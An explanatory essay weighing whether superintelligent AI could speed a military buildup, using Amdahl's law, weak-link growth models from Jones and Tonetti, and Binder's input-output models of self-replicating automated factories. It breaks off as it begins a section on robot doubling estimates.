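# Whether superintelligent design can substitute for physical capital and time in a military buildup

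## What the dispute is about

A military buildup is a rapid increase in a state's stock of weapons and in the industry that makes them. Its pace depends on physical capital, meaning buildings, machines, tooling and infrastructure, and on the time needed to put that capital in place. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including engineering and management, could loosen both constraints. They expect industrial output to double within about a year, or faster, once such systems and the robots they control take over the labour. Many defence and industrial analysts disagree. They expect the need for tooling, materials, explosives, testing and skilled trades to keep production much closer to its present pace.

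The answer affects how much military advantage a state would gain by reaching superintelligence eighteen months before its rival. If factories can double in a year, the state could build a far larger arsenal before the rival catches up, but if a new missile plant still takes five years, it would mostly have designs rather than weapons by then.

Both sides can expect superintelligence within a few years and still disagree about how quickly it would build missiles. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories.

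### From a design to a stockpile

Suppose a state wants several thousand cruise missiles of a new design. Engineers design the missile and the process for making it. Testers fire prototypes, freeze and shake components, and send failures back to the designers until the missile passes qualification (the tests and inspections that a part, plant or weapon must pass before the buyer accepts it). The manufacturer orders tooling (the moulds, jigs and test rigs specific to this missile) and builds or refits a plant. Suppliers deliver metals, electronics and energetics (explosives, propellants and related chemicals). The plant hires and trains a workforce. Output then climbs, often slowly, as workers find and fix faults on the line, until it reaches the planned throughput, measured in finished missiles per month or year.

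Planners estimating how long a military buildup will take use two measures, lead time and build time. Lead time runs from placing an order to receiving the item, including any wait in the supplier's queue, while build time covers only production. In a hypothetical case, a forging press takes nine months to build and its maker has 27 months of earlier orders to fill first, so the lead time is 36 months. If better management cut every build time in the queue by a third, the lead time would fall to 24 months. A government could instead order the maker to serve a missile plant first, which would cut the plant's lead time to nine months without any gain in productivity, but every customer the plant jumped ahead of would wait nine months longer. Short delivery times for one favoured project are therefore weak evidence about how fast a whole industry could grow.

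### Substituting for capital and substituting for time

People who say that superintelligence would speed up a buildup often run two claims together. One is that better design lowers the amount of capital needed for a given military effect. The other is that better management, or robots, shortens the time needed to create capital. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *K* be the stock of capital, *a* the number of weapons that each unit of capital turns out per year, and *e* the military effect of each weapon. Then

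effect added per year = *e* × *a* × *K*.

Better design raises *e* and *a*. Better management and robot labour raise the speed at which *K* grows.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 missiles a year and half of them hit their targets, for a total of 500 hits. A better seeker raises the hit rate to 80 per cent, and a simpler airframe halves the machine time per missile, so the plant now makes 2,000 missiles, of which 1,600 hit. Better design has more than tripled the plant's military effect without any new construction. A second plant would still take, say, four years to open, and showing that it could open in two would require separate evidence.

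The claims interact. A weapon with fewer and more ordinary parts may need a simpler plant, which is quicker to build. But a new design can also make existing tooling useless, so that raising *e* delays output. A gain in *e* may also be temporary. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that in Ukraine each advance in drones has led to countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple netting. He adds that firepower between well-armed opponents is so heavy that no system survives long, so even a military with very capable AI would depend on how fast it could replace its losses. On this view, better design raises the value of each weapon for a while, but throughput still limits the whole force.

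### The fast view

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects automated AI researchers to produce superintelligence, and his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes how it would come to be used in factories. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, a weaker condition than superintelligence.) He thinks robotics is mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms and only secondarily one of hardware, so superintelligent researchers would probably solve it. AI would first take over factory management from humans and direct human workers, and later robots would run the factories alone.

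Aschenbrenner makes the economic step in the argument in a footnote. He says factories do not already build more factories until they cover the planet because labour is in short supply. With a fixed workforce, each additional machine adds less output. If factories make robots and robots do the work, the workforce grows along with the machines and the diminishing returns go away.

The military result, as he puts it, would be ["millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones"](#).

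The same passage of *Situational Awareness* puts economic growth in the tens of per cent a year, while the earlier chapter mentions 30 per cent and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Over five years, growth of 30 per cent a year would make an economy 3.7 times larger, while one doubling a year would make it 32 times larger.

Aschenbrenner also cites the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The war is good evidence for the value of better weapons, the *e* in the formula, but not for how quickly anyone could build them, since the coalition already owned its arsenals. He grants that unknown frictions could slow things down, and that robots might cause "a few years of delay" while developers test them in the physical world and factories produce the first generation. He also expects societies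 to resist the spread of robot factories, though he thinks competition might force states to drop such barriers for military production.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives dates and quantities for a similar story. It is a detailed narrative of one possible future, with two alternative endings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare forecasting a superintelligence's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

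In the ending where the race continues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 to speed their military buildups. Governments waive red tape there, and AI acts as central planner, instructing human workers in every detail of factory construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new capacity makes weapons and some makes consumer goods, but most of it makes more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that such an economy would double in size in about a year if it had to stand alone, and in less time because it can buy from the ordinary economy around it. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who is on the optimistic side, puts current production of humanoid robots in the thousands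 or tens of thousands. The scenario's million also counts other types, such as autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, so the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

The scenario gets to a million robots a month by converting existing factories. In the other ending, where the leading company slows down to make its AI safe, *AI 2027* calls the bottleneck "physical" and gives a rough calculation. American plants build about a million cars a month, and if a tenth of them were converted, they might make 100,000 robots a month. The company starts converting plants in February 2028 and projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year. At one robot per car, that would take all of the country's car-making capacity, so the projection must depend on robots being easier to make than cars, on new plants, or both.

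Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a footnote that no industry has ever converted its assembly lines so fast. They argue that superintelligences could manage the work more closely, staying on the phone with every worker to explain which piece goes where and with every supplier at once to track each part. As a precedent, they cite a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that Elon Musk had one of the world's largest data centres built in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it "with a massive grain of salt". Even if the remark is accurate, it concerns the time needed to put up and wire a building full of equipment that other firms had made, and doesn't cover the lead times for that equipment.

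*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a review of the scenario's predictions by its authors, found events moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. That figure is for progress in AI. The scenario's predictions about factories can't be checked yet because their dates have not arrived.

### The slow view

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer who founded a military software team, takes the other side in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon* (2025), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He traces a weapon's development from battlefield observations to an idea, basic research, a prototype, testing, and production at scale. He argues that skilled human intelligence is the scarcest input at each step today. AGI would make intelligence plentiful, and value would move to what stayed scarce, which for Lavelle means laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks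 that carry combat data home.

He gives a different reason for each step. Research needs measurements, because an AI that proposes a new material or engine can't correct its predictions until a laboratory makes and tests it. People disagree about how far simulation can replace such tests. Production needs retooled lines, raw materials and tradespeople, and general-purpose robots are still clumsy at much of the work. Improvement needs reports from the field. For example, the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, succeeded only after pilots complained about its range and performance at altitude and engineers gave it a Merlin engine.

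Yet Lavelle expects AGI to accelerate the whole cycle of military innovation, and writes that it could shift the tempo "from decades to mere weeks". This is consistent with the previous point only if the plants and test ranges already exist when the designs arrive. He recommends preparing them in advance: flexible factories that can switch products quickly, kept busy by steady orders for cheap weapons with short service lives, and funded partly with money now spent on maintaining old weapons. His disagreement with *AI 2027* is one of degree, but the two also assume different kinds of AI. Lavelle has in mind AI that can do whatever a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection, whereas *AI 2027* assumes superintelligence that designs its own robots and soon commands millions of them.

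Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, raises a sharper objection by asking what the robots will build their factories with. If other robots mine and transport the materials, those robots need factories too, and the circle has no obvious starting point. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid this circularity by starting from the human economy. The early robot industry buys or cannibalises what people have already built, and procures its own raw materials and energy only once it is as large as the human economy. The robot industry's first few doublings therefore depend on existing mines, chemical plants and parts makers, and those doublings would matter most in a buildup lasting two or three years.

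Cotra and Lee disagree about robots in much the same way. They are debating when AI could maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure without any people, which is far more demanding than a fast buildup. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, chiefly because she believes today's robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. He expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from the first robot with all the relevant human abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. But he accepts that AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth, before fully autonomous factories. That stage may matter most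 for a buildup in the first years after superintelligence.

### What instant design would buy

A piece of arithmetic from computing shows how much turns on the physical steps. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total. If a fraction *p* of the job runs *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by

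1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a hypothetical weapons programme takes ten years from first sketch to full-rate production, with the steps done one after another: three years of design, two of testing, three of tooling and plant, one of securing materials and workers, and one of rising output. If design were ten times faster, the whole programme would be 1.37 times faster. If design were instantaneous, the other steps would still take seven years, so the programme would be 1.43 times faster, which is the most that greater intelligence could achieve if applied to design alone.

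The picture changes once AI shortens the other steps as well.

| Case | Years to full-rate production | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1 |
| Instant design, other steps unchanged | 7 | 1.43 |
| Instant design, other steps twice as fast | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Instant design, other steps ten times as fast, testing unchanged | 2.5 | 4 |
| Instant design, all other steps ten times as fast | 0.7 | 14 |

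Cutting the programme to one year requires everything after design to go seven times faster. The fourth row shows how fragile that result is. Testing took up only a fifth of the original programme, but if it cannot be sped up, it accounts for four-fifths of what is left. The slow view therefore requires only one physical step that can be neither sped up nor bypassed.

This arithmetic can overstate or understate the time saved in real programmes. It overstates the saving when steps overlap. If builders break ground on the plant after one year of design, it is ready in year four. Instant design brings that forward to year three, which saves one year instead of three. The arithmetic understates the saving when a good designer shrinks the later steps, which Amdahl's law treats as a fixed amount of work, by choosing parts that existing machines can make and materials that suppliers already stock.

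The law also describes a single programme, while Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* describe a sequence in which the robots from one round of factories help to build the next. This compounding could eventually far outweigh any one-off saving in design. But it begins only once the first new or converted factories are running, and existing people and machines would have to build or convert those.

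## Growth models in which the scarcest task limits output

Amdahl's law leaves out substitution. Manufacturers can often use more of the inputs that have become cheap and less of those that are still scarce. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Between engineering and machinery, σ is the percentage by which producers increase the engineering they use per machine when engineering becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to machinery.

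The constant-elasticity production function turns this number into a forecast of output. Let *D* be design effort and *K* physical capital, with equal weights. Output is

*Y* = (½ *D*^ρ + ½ *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If *D* and *K* both start at 1, output is 1. AI then raises *D* to 100 while *K* stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, the sum in the brackets is 0.505, and output rises to 1.98. Raising *D* without limit would bring output no higher than 2, but doubling *K* with *D* at 100 would bring it to 3.92. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of *D* × *K*, so output rises to 10. At an elasticity of 2, output rises to about 30 and can keep growing without limit as *D* increases.

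When the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below one, each input is essential and the scarce one limits output. Economists call such an input a weak link. Michael Kremer built a growth theory on this idea in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle exploded because rubber seals turned brittle in the cold, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

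### Measuring past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the main attempt to quantify weak links. It models production as a long list of tasks. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from people to machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so if every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

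One model in which the scarcest task limits output sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. These probably overstate the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms moving tasks from workers to machines.

No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres, and to estimate the share of each task that machines had taken over, decade by decade. Based on its answers, they estimated that American businesses automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year from 1950 to 2023. From 1987 to 2017, the rate was 2.4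 per cent in motor vehicles and 4.2 per cent in computers.

Jones and Tonetti combine the answers with official productivity data and estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

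Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the result depends heavily on the automation rate that ChatGPT reported. If the true rate is half that, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1. The printed instructions for the motor industry also refer to the share of "farms" that had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

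### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again.

The model's forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above trend. In this case, whether machines will eventually be able to do every task makes no visible difference for the first 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. Infinite income is a sign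 that the equations no longer apply, but growth would be extraordinary well before that point.

Whether growth settles down or explodes depends on the strength of the research loop. Growth explodes if a 1 per cent rise in research spending eventually raises output by more than 1 per cent, but if output rises by less, each turn of the loop is weaker than the last and growth settles down. Jones and Tonetti put the rise in output at 0.95 per cent for business as a whole and 2.06 per cent for computers. The business figure is close to the threshold and depends on ChatGPT's labels. In their approximate formula, an automation rate a tenth higher would raise it to about 1.06, and halving the rate would cut it to 0.57. Loops this close to the threshold change growth slowly, so the next few decades would look similar either way, but the long-run forecast could easily change from settling down to exploding.

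The estimates have changed between versions. The figures above come from the March 2026 draft, which carries a warning on its title page that the numbers may change. In February, the two economists expected weak links to delay explosive growth by 75 years, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of their seminar. By May, Jones was showing a faster version of the computer-industry future in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk at Stanford, while the slow one had barely changed. In July, the blog Bayesian Investor discussed a version with an elasticity of 0.2 and growth of 13 per cent by 2040 in the fast case.

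### Why infinite software adds about 2 per cent

In the same talk, Jones said that having infinite software today would make Americans about 2 per cent richer, because software makes up about 2 per cent of GDP. The extra software would not produce more steel or drive more lorries, so the rest of the economy would limit the gain.

Jones and Tonetti derive the result. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

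(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Infinite software raises output by roughly software's share of costs only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. At the paper's preferred elasticity of 0.3, it raises output by about 0.9 per cent. The paper applies the same formula to all cognitive work, which it puts at a third of GDP.

| Elasticity | Output when *D* rises to 100 | Output with infinite software | Output with infinite cognitive work |
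|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited | unlimited |

According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay says that replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 per cent. The formula gives that figure when the elasticity is 0.2.

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves the people who used to do cognitive work idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour available for physical work would double. At an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise by nearly half instead of a fifth. It is optimistic to assume they would do the work equally well, but a state in a hurry would surely try to move them, and AI that talks each worker through the job would help.

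### Whether the elasticity would hold

Economists mostly estimate elasticities from modest changes in wages and prices. A hundredfold increase in design effort is far outside that range, and the elasticity could move in either direction. A missile maker with unlimited engineers would start with the easy savings, such as less scrap and shorter machining times, and engineering would seem to be a good substitute for machinery. Once those savings ran out, every missile would still need propellant, and more engineering would add very little output. Over longer periods, the elasticity could rise again as firms find methods that nobody looked for while engineering was expensive.

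Computing offers some evidence about large price changes. Chips hold about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. If the elasticity is below one, the share should fall, because the price drops faster than use grows. This evidence is better than any from small price changes, but it concerns machines that needed people to tell them what to do, and superintelligence could make those decisions itself. In the essay version of his talk, Jones notes that computers invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert.

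Phil Trammell, a Stanford economist interviewed by the research group Epoch AI, doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. He describes a colleague who had to explain an argument to him by email and then discuss it on a call. An AI could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. Trammell concludes that the gains from AI may arrive later and more suddenly than task models predict. The same could happen in a factory if AI scheduling saved little time until AI also ran the shop floor.

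### Removing the scarce task

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. Tilling the soil stays on the list whether the farmer uses hand tools, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor, and a better method only makes the task cheaper. But engineers can sometimes redesign a product so that it no longer requires a particular task. Suppose a missile plant can cast 1,000 rocket motors a year and make enough of every other part for 3,000 missiles. Better machines for the other parts would not increase missile output. Redesigning the missile to fly on a small jet engine could triple output, if someone can supply 3,000 engines a year.

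The formula can represent such a redesign as infinite productivity at casting, but no one in the simulations directs research at the scarcest task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks in the model, while real firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottleneck.

This objection is a good one, but firms have always had those reasons to target bottlenecks. The past automation rates that Jones and Tonetti use already reflect a great deal of such effort, and the last tasks were still slow to automate. The objection would change the forecast by much only if AI researchers succeeded at the tasks where well-funded human researchers failed. They may, but the model can't be used to estimate how often.

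Coey also argues that the model's parameters could change. AI may make it easier to build on earlier discoveries and to choose promising experiments, which would make the research loop stronger than anything in the historical data. He also suggests adding digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, since slow-growing human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. Digital workers would help a software firm immediately, but a shipyard would also need robots to do the physical work.

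Coey's last suggestion bears more directly on factories. In the model, a machine either replaces the worker at a task or does nothing for the worker's productivity there. Coey asks what would happen if people and machines did bottleneck tasks together. For example, an AI instructor in a headset could help an inexperienced welder well before any robot learned to weld. Coey grants that extensions are far easier to propose than to model. The March draft, which appeared after he wrote, only partly addresses his complaint about extrapolating from the past. It includes a scenario in which all machines improve like computers, but it still doesn't model research aimed at particular bottlenecks.

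### When no task needs people

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but rejects its dates. He expects robots to match human workers at general physical labour around the end of the decade, and growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour.

Other theoretical work supports the possibility but doesn't settle the timing. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), an economy of complementary tasks still becomes fully automated, because machines improve at the next task in line about as fast as at the ones they already do. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In the model of *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep some of the work even with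 unlimited computing power only if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate, and few tasks in a munitions plant look like that.

Jones is closer to this camp than his simulations suggest. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) admitted to a professional bias towards steady growth but said he expected AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes if machines can do everything. Their forecast is slow mostly because they expect machines to take a long time to reach that point. Assuming superintelligence and capable robots from the start therefore removes much of the reason for the delay.

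Full automation would not necessarily make output double every year. In a fully automated economy, output is proportional to capital, and the growth rate equals the share of output invested times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. Jones and Tonetti start with 20 per cent of output invested, capital worth 2.5 years of output, and 5 per cent depreciation, which gives growth of 3 per cent. Even if the economy invested half its output, doubling in a year would require output per unit of capital to be about five times their figure. Bayesian Investor is right that human labour would stop being the limit, but wrong if he means that substitution would stop mattering, because a shortage of propellant or electricity would limit output just as a shortage of welders would.

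### What carries over to weapons

None of these papers models weapons production. The closest industry that Jones and Tonetti measure is motor vehicles, where total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017. That figure comes from firms selling to consumers in peacetime, so it is weak evidence of what a government could get from the same plants in an emergency.

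A forecast for the whole economy doesn't set an upper limit on weapons output either. If a state that spends 1 per cent of GDP on weapons shifted another 4 per cent to them, its weapons spending would rise fivefold without any economic growth. Whether missile output would rise as much depends on a few specific inputs. For these, the elasticity of substitution could be much lower than 0.3 for the first year or two, because a plant can't replace a missing explosive with more of its other inputs.

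The model's assumptions about construction are more optimistic than most defence planners' would be. New investment starts producing immediately, and capital is interchangeable, so a machine no longer needed for one task can take up another. In reality, a forging press can't mix propellant, and a new one may take years to arrive. Weak-link models can therefore show why abundant design alone might add little, but not how long the missing machines would take to build. Estimating that requires input-output models, which track each kind of machine and material separately.

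## Models of automated factories that build more factories

An input-output table records what each industry in a country buys from every other, such as how much ore goes into steel, how much steel into machinery, and how much machinery and electricity into mining the ore. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American war planners later paid for such tables to learn how quickly industry could switch to making arms. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

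Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this mathematics to modern American data in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He summarised the work in an essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He estimates that the economy could double every 9 to 14 months if machines did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed as they are.

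### Calculating the growth rate

A made-up economy with two industries can illustrate the method. Making $100 of machines uses $50 of metal. Machine factories need $1 of installed machines for every dollar of yearly output, and metal factories need $2. Machines lose a tenth of their value each year, and robots do all the work at no cost.

To make $100 of machines a year, the economy needs $100 of installed machines in its machine works and another $100 in its metal works, which supply the $50 of metal. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock of $200. The stock therefore grows at 40 per cent a year, and output grows with it as long as the economy keeps making twice as much machinery as metal. If both works ran for twice as many hours a day, half the installed machines would be enough, and growth would rise to 90 per cent.

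Binder does the same sum for 398 industries at once. Let *x* be the list of their outputs. The matrix *A* holds the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *B* the capital goods it must own, and *D* the capital goods it must replace each year. If every industry grows at the same rate *g* and nobody consumes anything, output has to cover three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

This is an eigenvalue problem. Only one value of *g*, the Von Neumann growth rate, allows every industry to have positive output. The matching *x* is the mix of industries that can sustain that growth.

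Binder uses data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, an American statistical agency, taking materials from its 2017 tables and buildings and equipment from its records of fixed assets. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that firms use but don't own, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Working hours matter a great deal, as they do in the two-industry example. Binder uses a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce in an emergency, running around the clock with pauses for maintenance. He also calculates the maximum output if every plant ran all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two.

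The table gives the doubling times, in months, that follow from his growth rates as he adds each cost in turn.

| Costs included | Today's hours | Emergency hours | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Plus construction lags | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Much of the fast growth in these models comes from reinvestment. In a fully automated version of Jones and Tonetti's economy, investing all output instead of a fifth would raise growth from 3 to 35 per cent a year. Binder gets a higher figure because a self-reproducing economy would not build houses, shops or clinics, and its plants would run day and night. Countries today lack the workers to reinvest on this scale.

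### What the costs include

Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes it replaces about four full-time workers because it hardly ever stops. If its labor were worth $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in about six weeks. For computing, he uses a published estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

At emergency hours, these costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in them cuts the rate to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although Binder writes in the essay that such an increase would make no significant difference. Binder puts the current price of a humanoid robot in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a state that began its buildup before robot makers reached mass production would at first face something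 like the tenfold case.

The energy figure is also optimistic. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining and drilling, which he says allows for both poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels to renewable power, and gets a growth rate of 0.70 before lags. But when he models the switch directly, using costs projected for 2030, the rate falls to 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. Four hours of storage would not power a steelworks through the night. The 14-month figure therefore applies to a state that keeps burning coal and gas, which a government in an arms race might well do for the first doubling or two.

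The last row of the table assumes that people reinvest a little over half of output, which is the optimal share in a standard economic model when returns are high. Binder thinks rivalry would push the share higher. If two countries start with equal output and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, then after two years a country that does so has about twice the output of one that reinvests half.

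### Why waiting limits growth

Construction lags have a modest effect in the table because Binder assumes short ones, averaging six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Capital goes into a project gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time. A six-month lag therefore corresponds to a building that takes a year. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

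An economy with a single industry makes the effect of longer lags easy to see. Let *k* be its growth rate when new plant works at once, and *L* the lag in years. The plants that open today are the ones it ordered *L* years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(−*gL*). Its growth rate is therefore

*g* = *k* · exp(−*gL*).

Both sides contain *g*, because when growth is faster, more is lost with every month of waiting. The table gives the resulting doubling times for *k* = 0.8, close to Binder's rate at emergency hours, and for capital that is ten times as productive.

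| Lag | Doubling time, *k* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| Half a year | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| One year | 17 months | 5 months |
| Two years | 22 months | 8 months |

A tenfold rise in *k* makes growth ten times faster with no lag, but only about 2.7 times faster with a two-year lag. Superintelligent engineers who designed far more productive machinery would lose most of the benefit if the plants to house it still took four years to build. The lag also matters more as machinery improves. Removing a two-year lag roughly doubles growth when *k* is 0.8, but makes it nearly eight times faster when *k* is 8.

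The single-industry equation underestimates growth when only some of the capital is slow to build. Buildings make up about half the capital in Binder's full model. With a two-year lag on buildings and none on equipment, the model's growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, while the equation gives 0.38. An economy growing at 0.49 still doubles in 17 months, so long construction times alone would not reduce growth to the few per cent a year that most economists expect.

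### Starting from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To reach that mix, the United States would have to raise machinery from 1.1 per cent of its output to about 17 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 per cent to nearly 7 per cent.

Binder therefore built a second model, with industries grouped into 71 sectors, to describe the transition from one mix to the other. In this model, a planner decides at every moment how much each sector produces and where new capital goes. Binder assumes that households keep consuming what they consume now, that foreign trade continues at its present level, and that machines can do every job from the first day.

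The machinery and metals sectors double within months because they start small and the rest of the economy can supply them. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy.

| Assumptions | Years until energy output doubles | Further years until it doubles again |
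|---|---|---|
| Emergency hours, no lag, full reinvestment | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Emergency hours, half-year lag, half of output invested | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Emergency hours, one-year lag, 30 per cent invested | 6.7 | more than 3 |
| Today's hours, no lag, full reinvestment | 4.3 | 1.9 |

Even in the best case, energy output takes more than two years to double after full automation. With plausible lags and savings rates, the first doubling takes about four to five years and the next takes about half as long. Investing more than about 70 per cent of output does not shorten the first doubling any further, because the industries that make machines and structures can't grow any faster. Reusing existing capital shortens it by a few months at most.

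The slow start weakens one of the essay's military conclusions. Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production. That holds when both economies have reached the fast-growing mix and reinvest nearly everything. In the second row of the table, the leader reaches four times today's energy output after 6.6 years. A rival following the same path two years behind would then have a little more than twice today's output, so the leader's advantage would be less than twofold.

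### Building weapons by a deadline

Energy output is a poor guide to how many missiles a state could make in its first two or three years, since weapons are a small part of a large economy. But these models can help determine whether a state in a hurry should build factories or weapons first.

A finished missile does not help make anything else, so it counts as consumption in Binder's equations. If a state wants the largest possible stockpile by a fixed date, and the same plants can make either weapons or more plants, it should reinvest everything until 1/*g* years before the date and then make only weapons. The switch comes about 20 months before the deadline if the doubling time is 14 months, and about 13 months before if it is 9 months.

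| Years to the deadline | Gain from reinvesting first, 14-month doubling | Gain from reinvesting first, 9-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 2.4 times | 9 times |

The gains are relative to a state that makes weapons from the first day. They overstate the benefit of reinvestment because they assume the fast-growing mix of industries is already in place. Over two years, factories that build factories add almost nothing at the slower rate and about a third at the faster one, but over five years they could decide the outcome.

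A buildup that must have an effect within two or three years would therefore depend mainly on how much existing industry the state could convert to weapons production and how soon it could open a few particular plants. An eighteen-month lead in AI falls within that period, so for self-replicating factories to be decisive, the lead would have to last longer or the state would have to begin automating its industry well before it reached superintelligence.

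### Estimates from robots

In a Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar used two methods to estimate how long a stock of robots would take to double. They assumed today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

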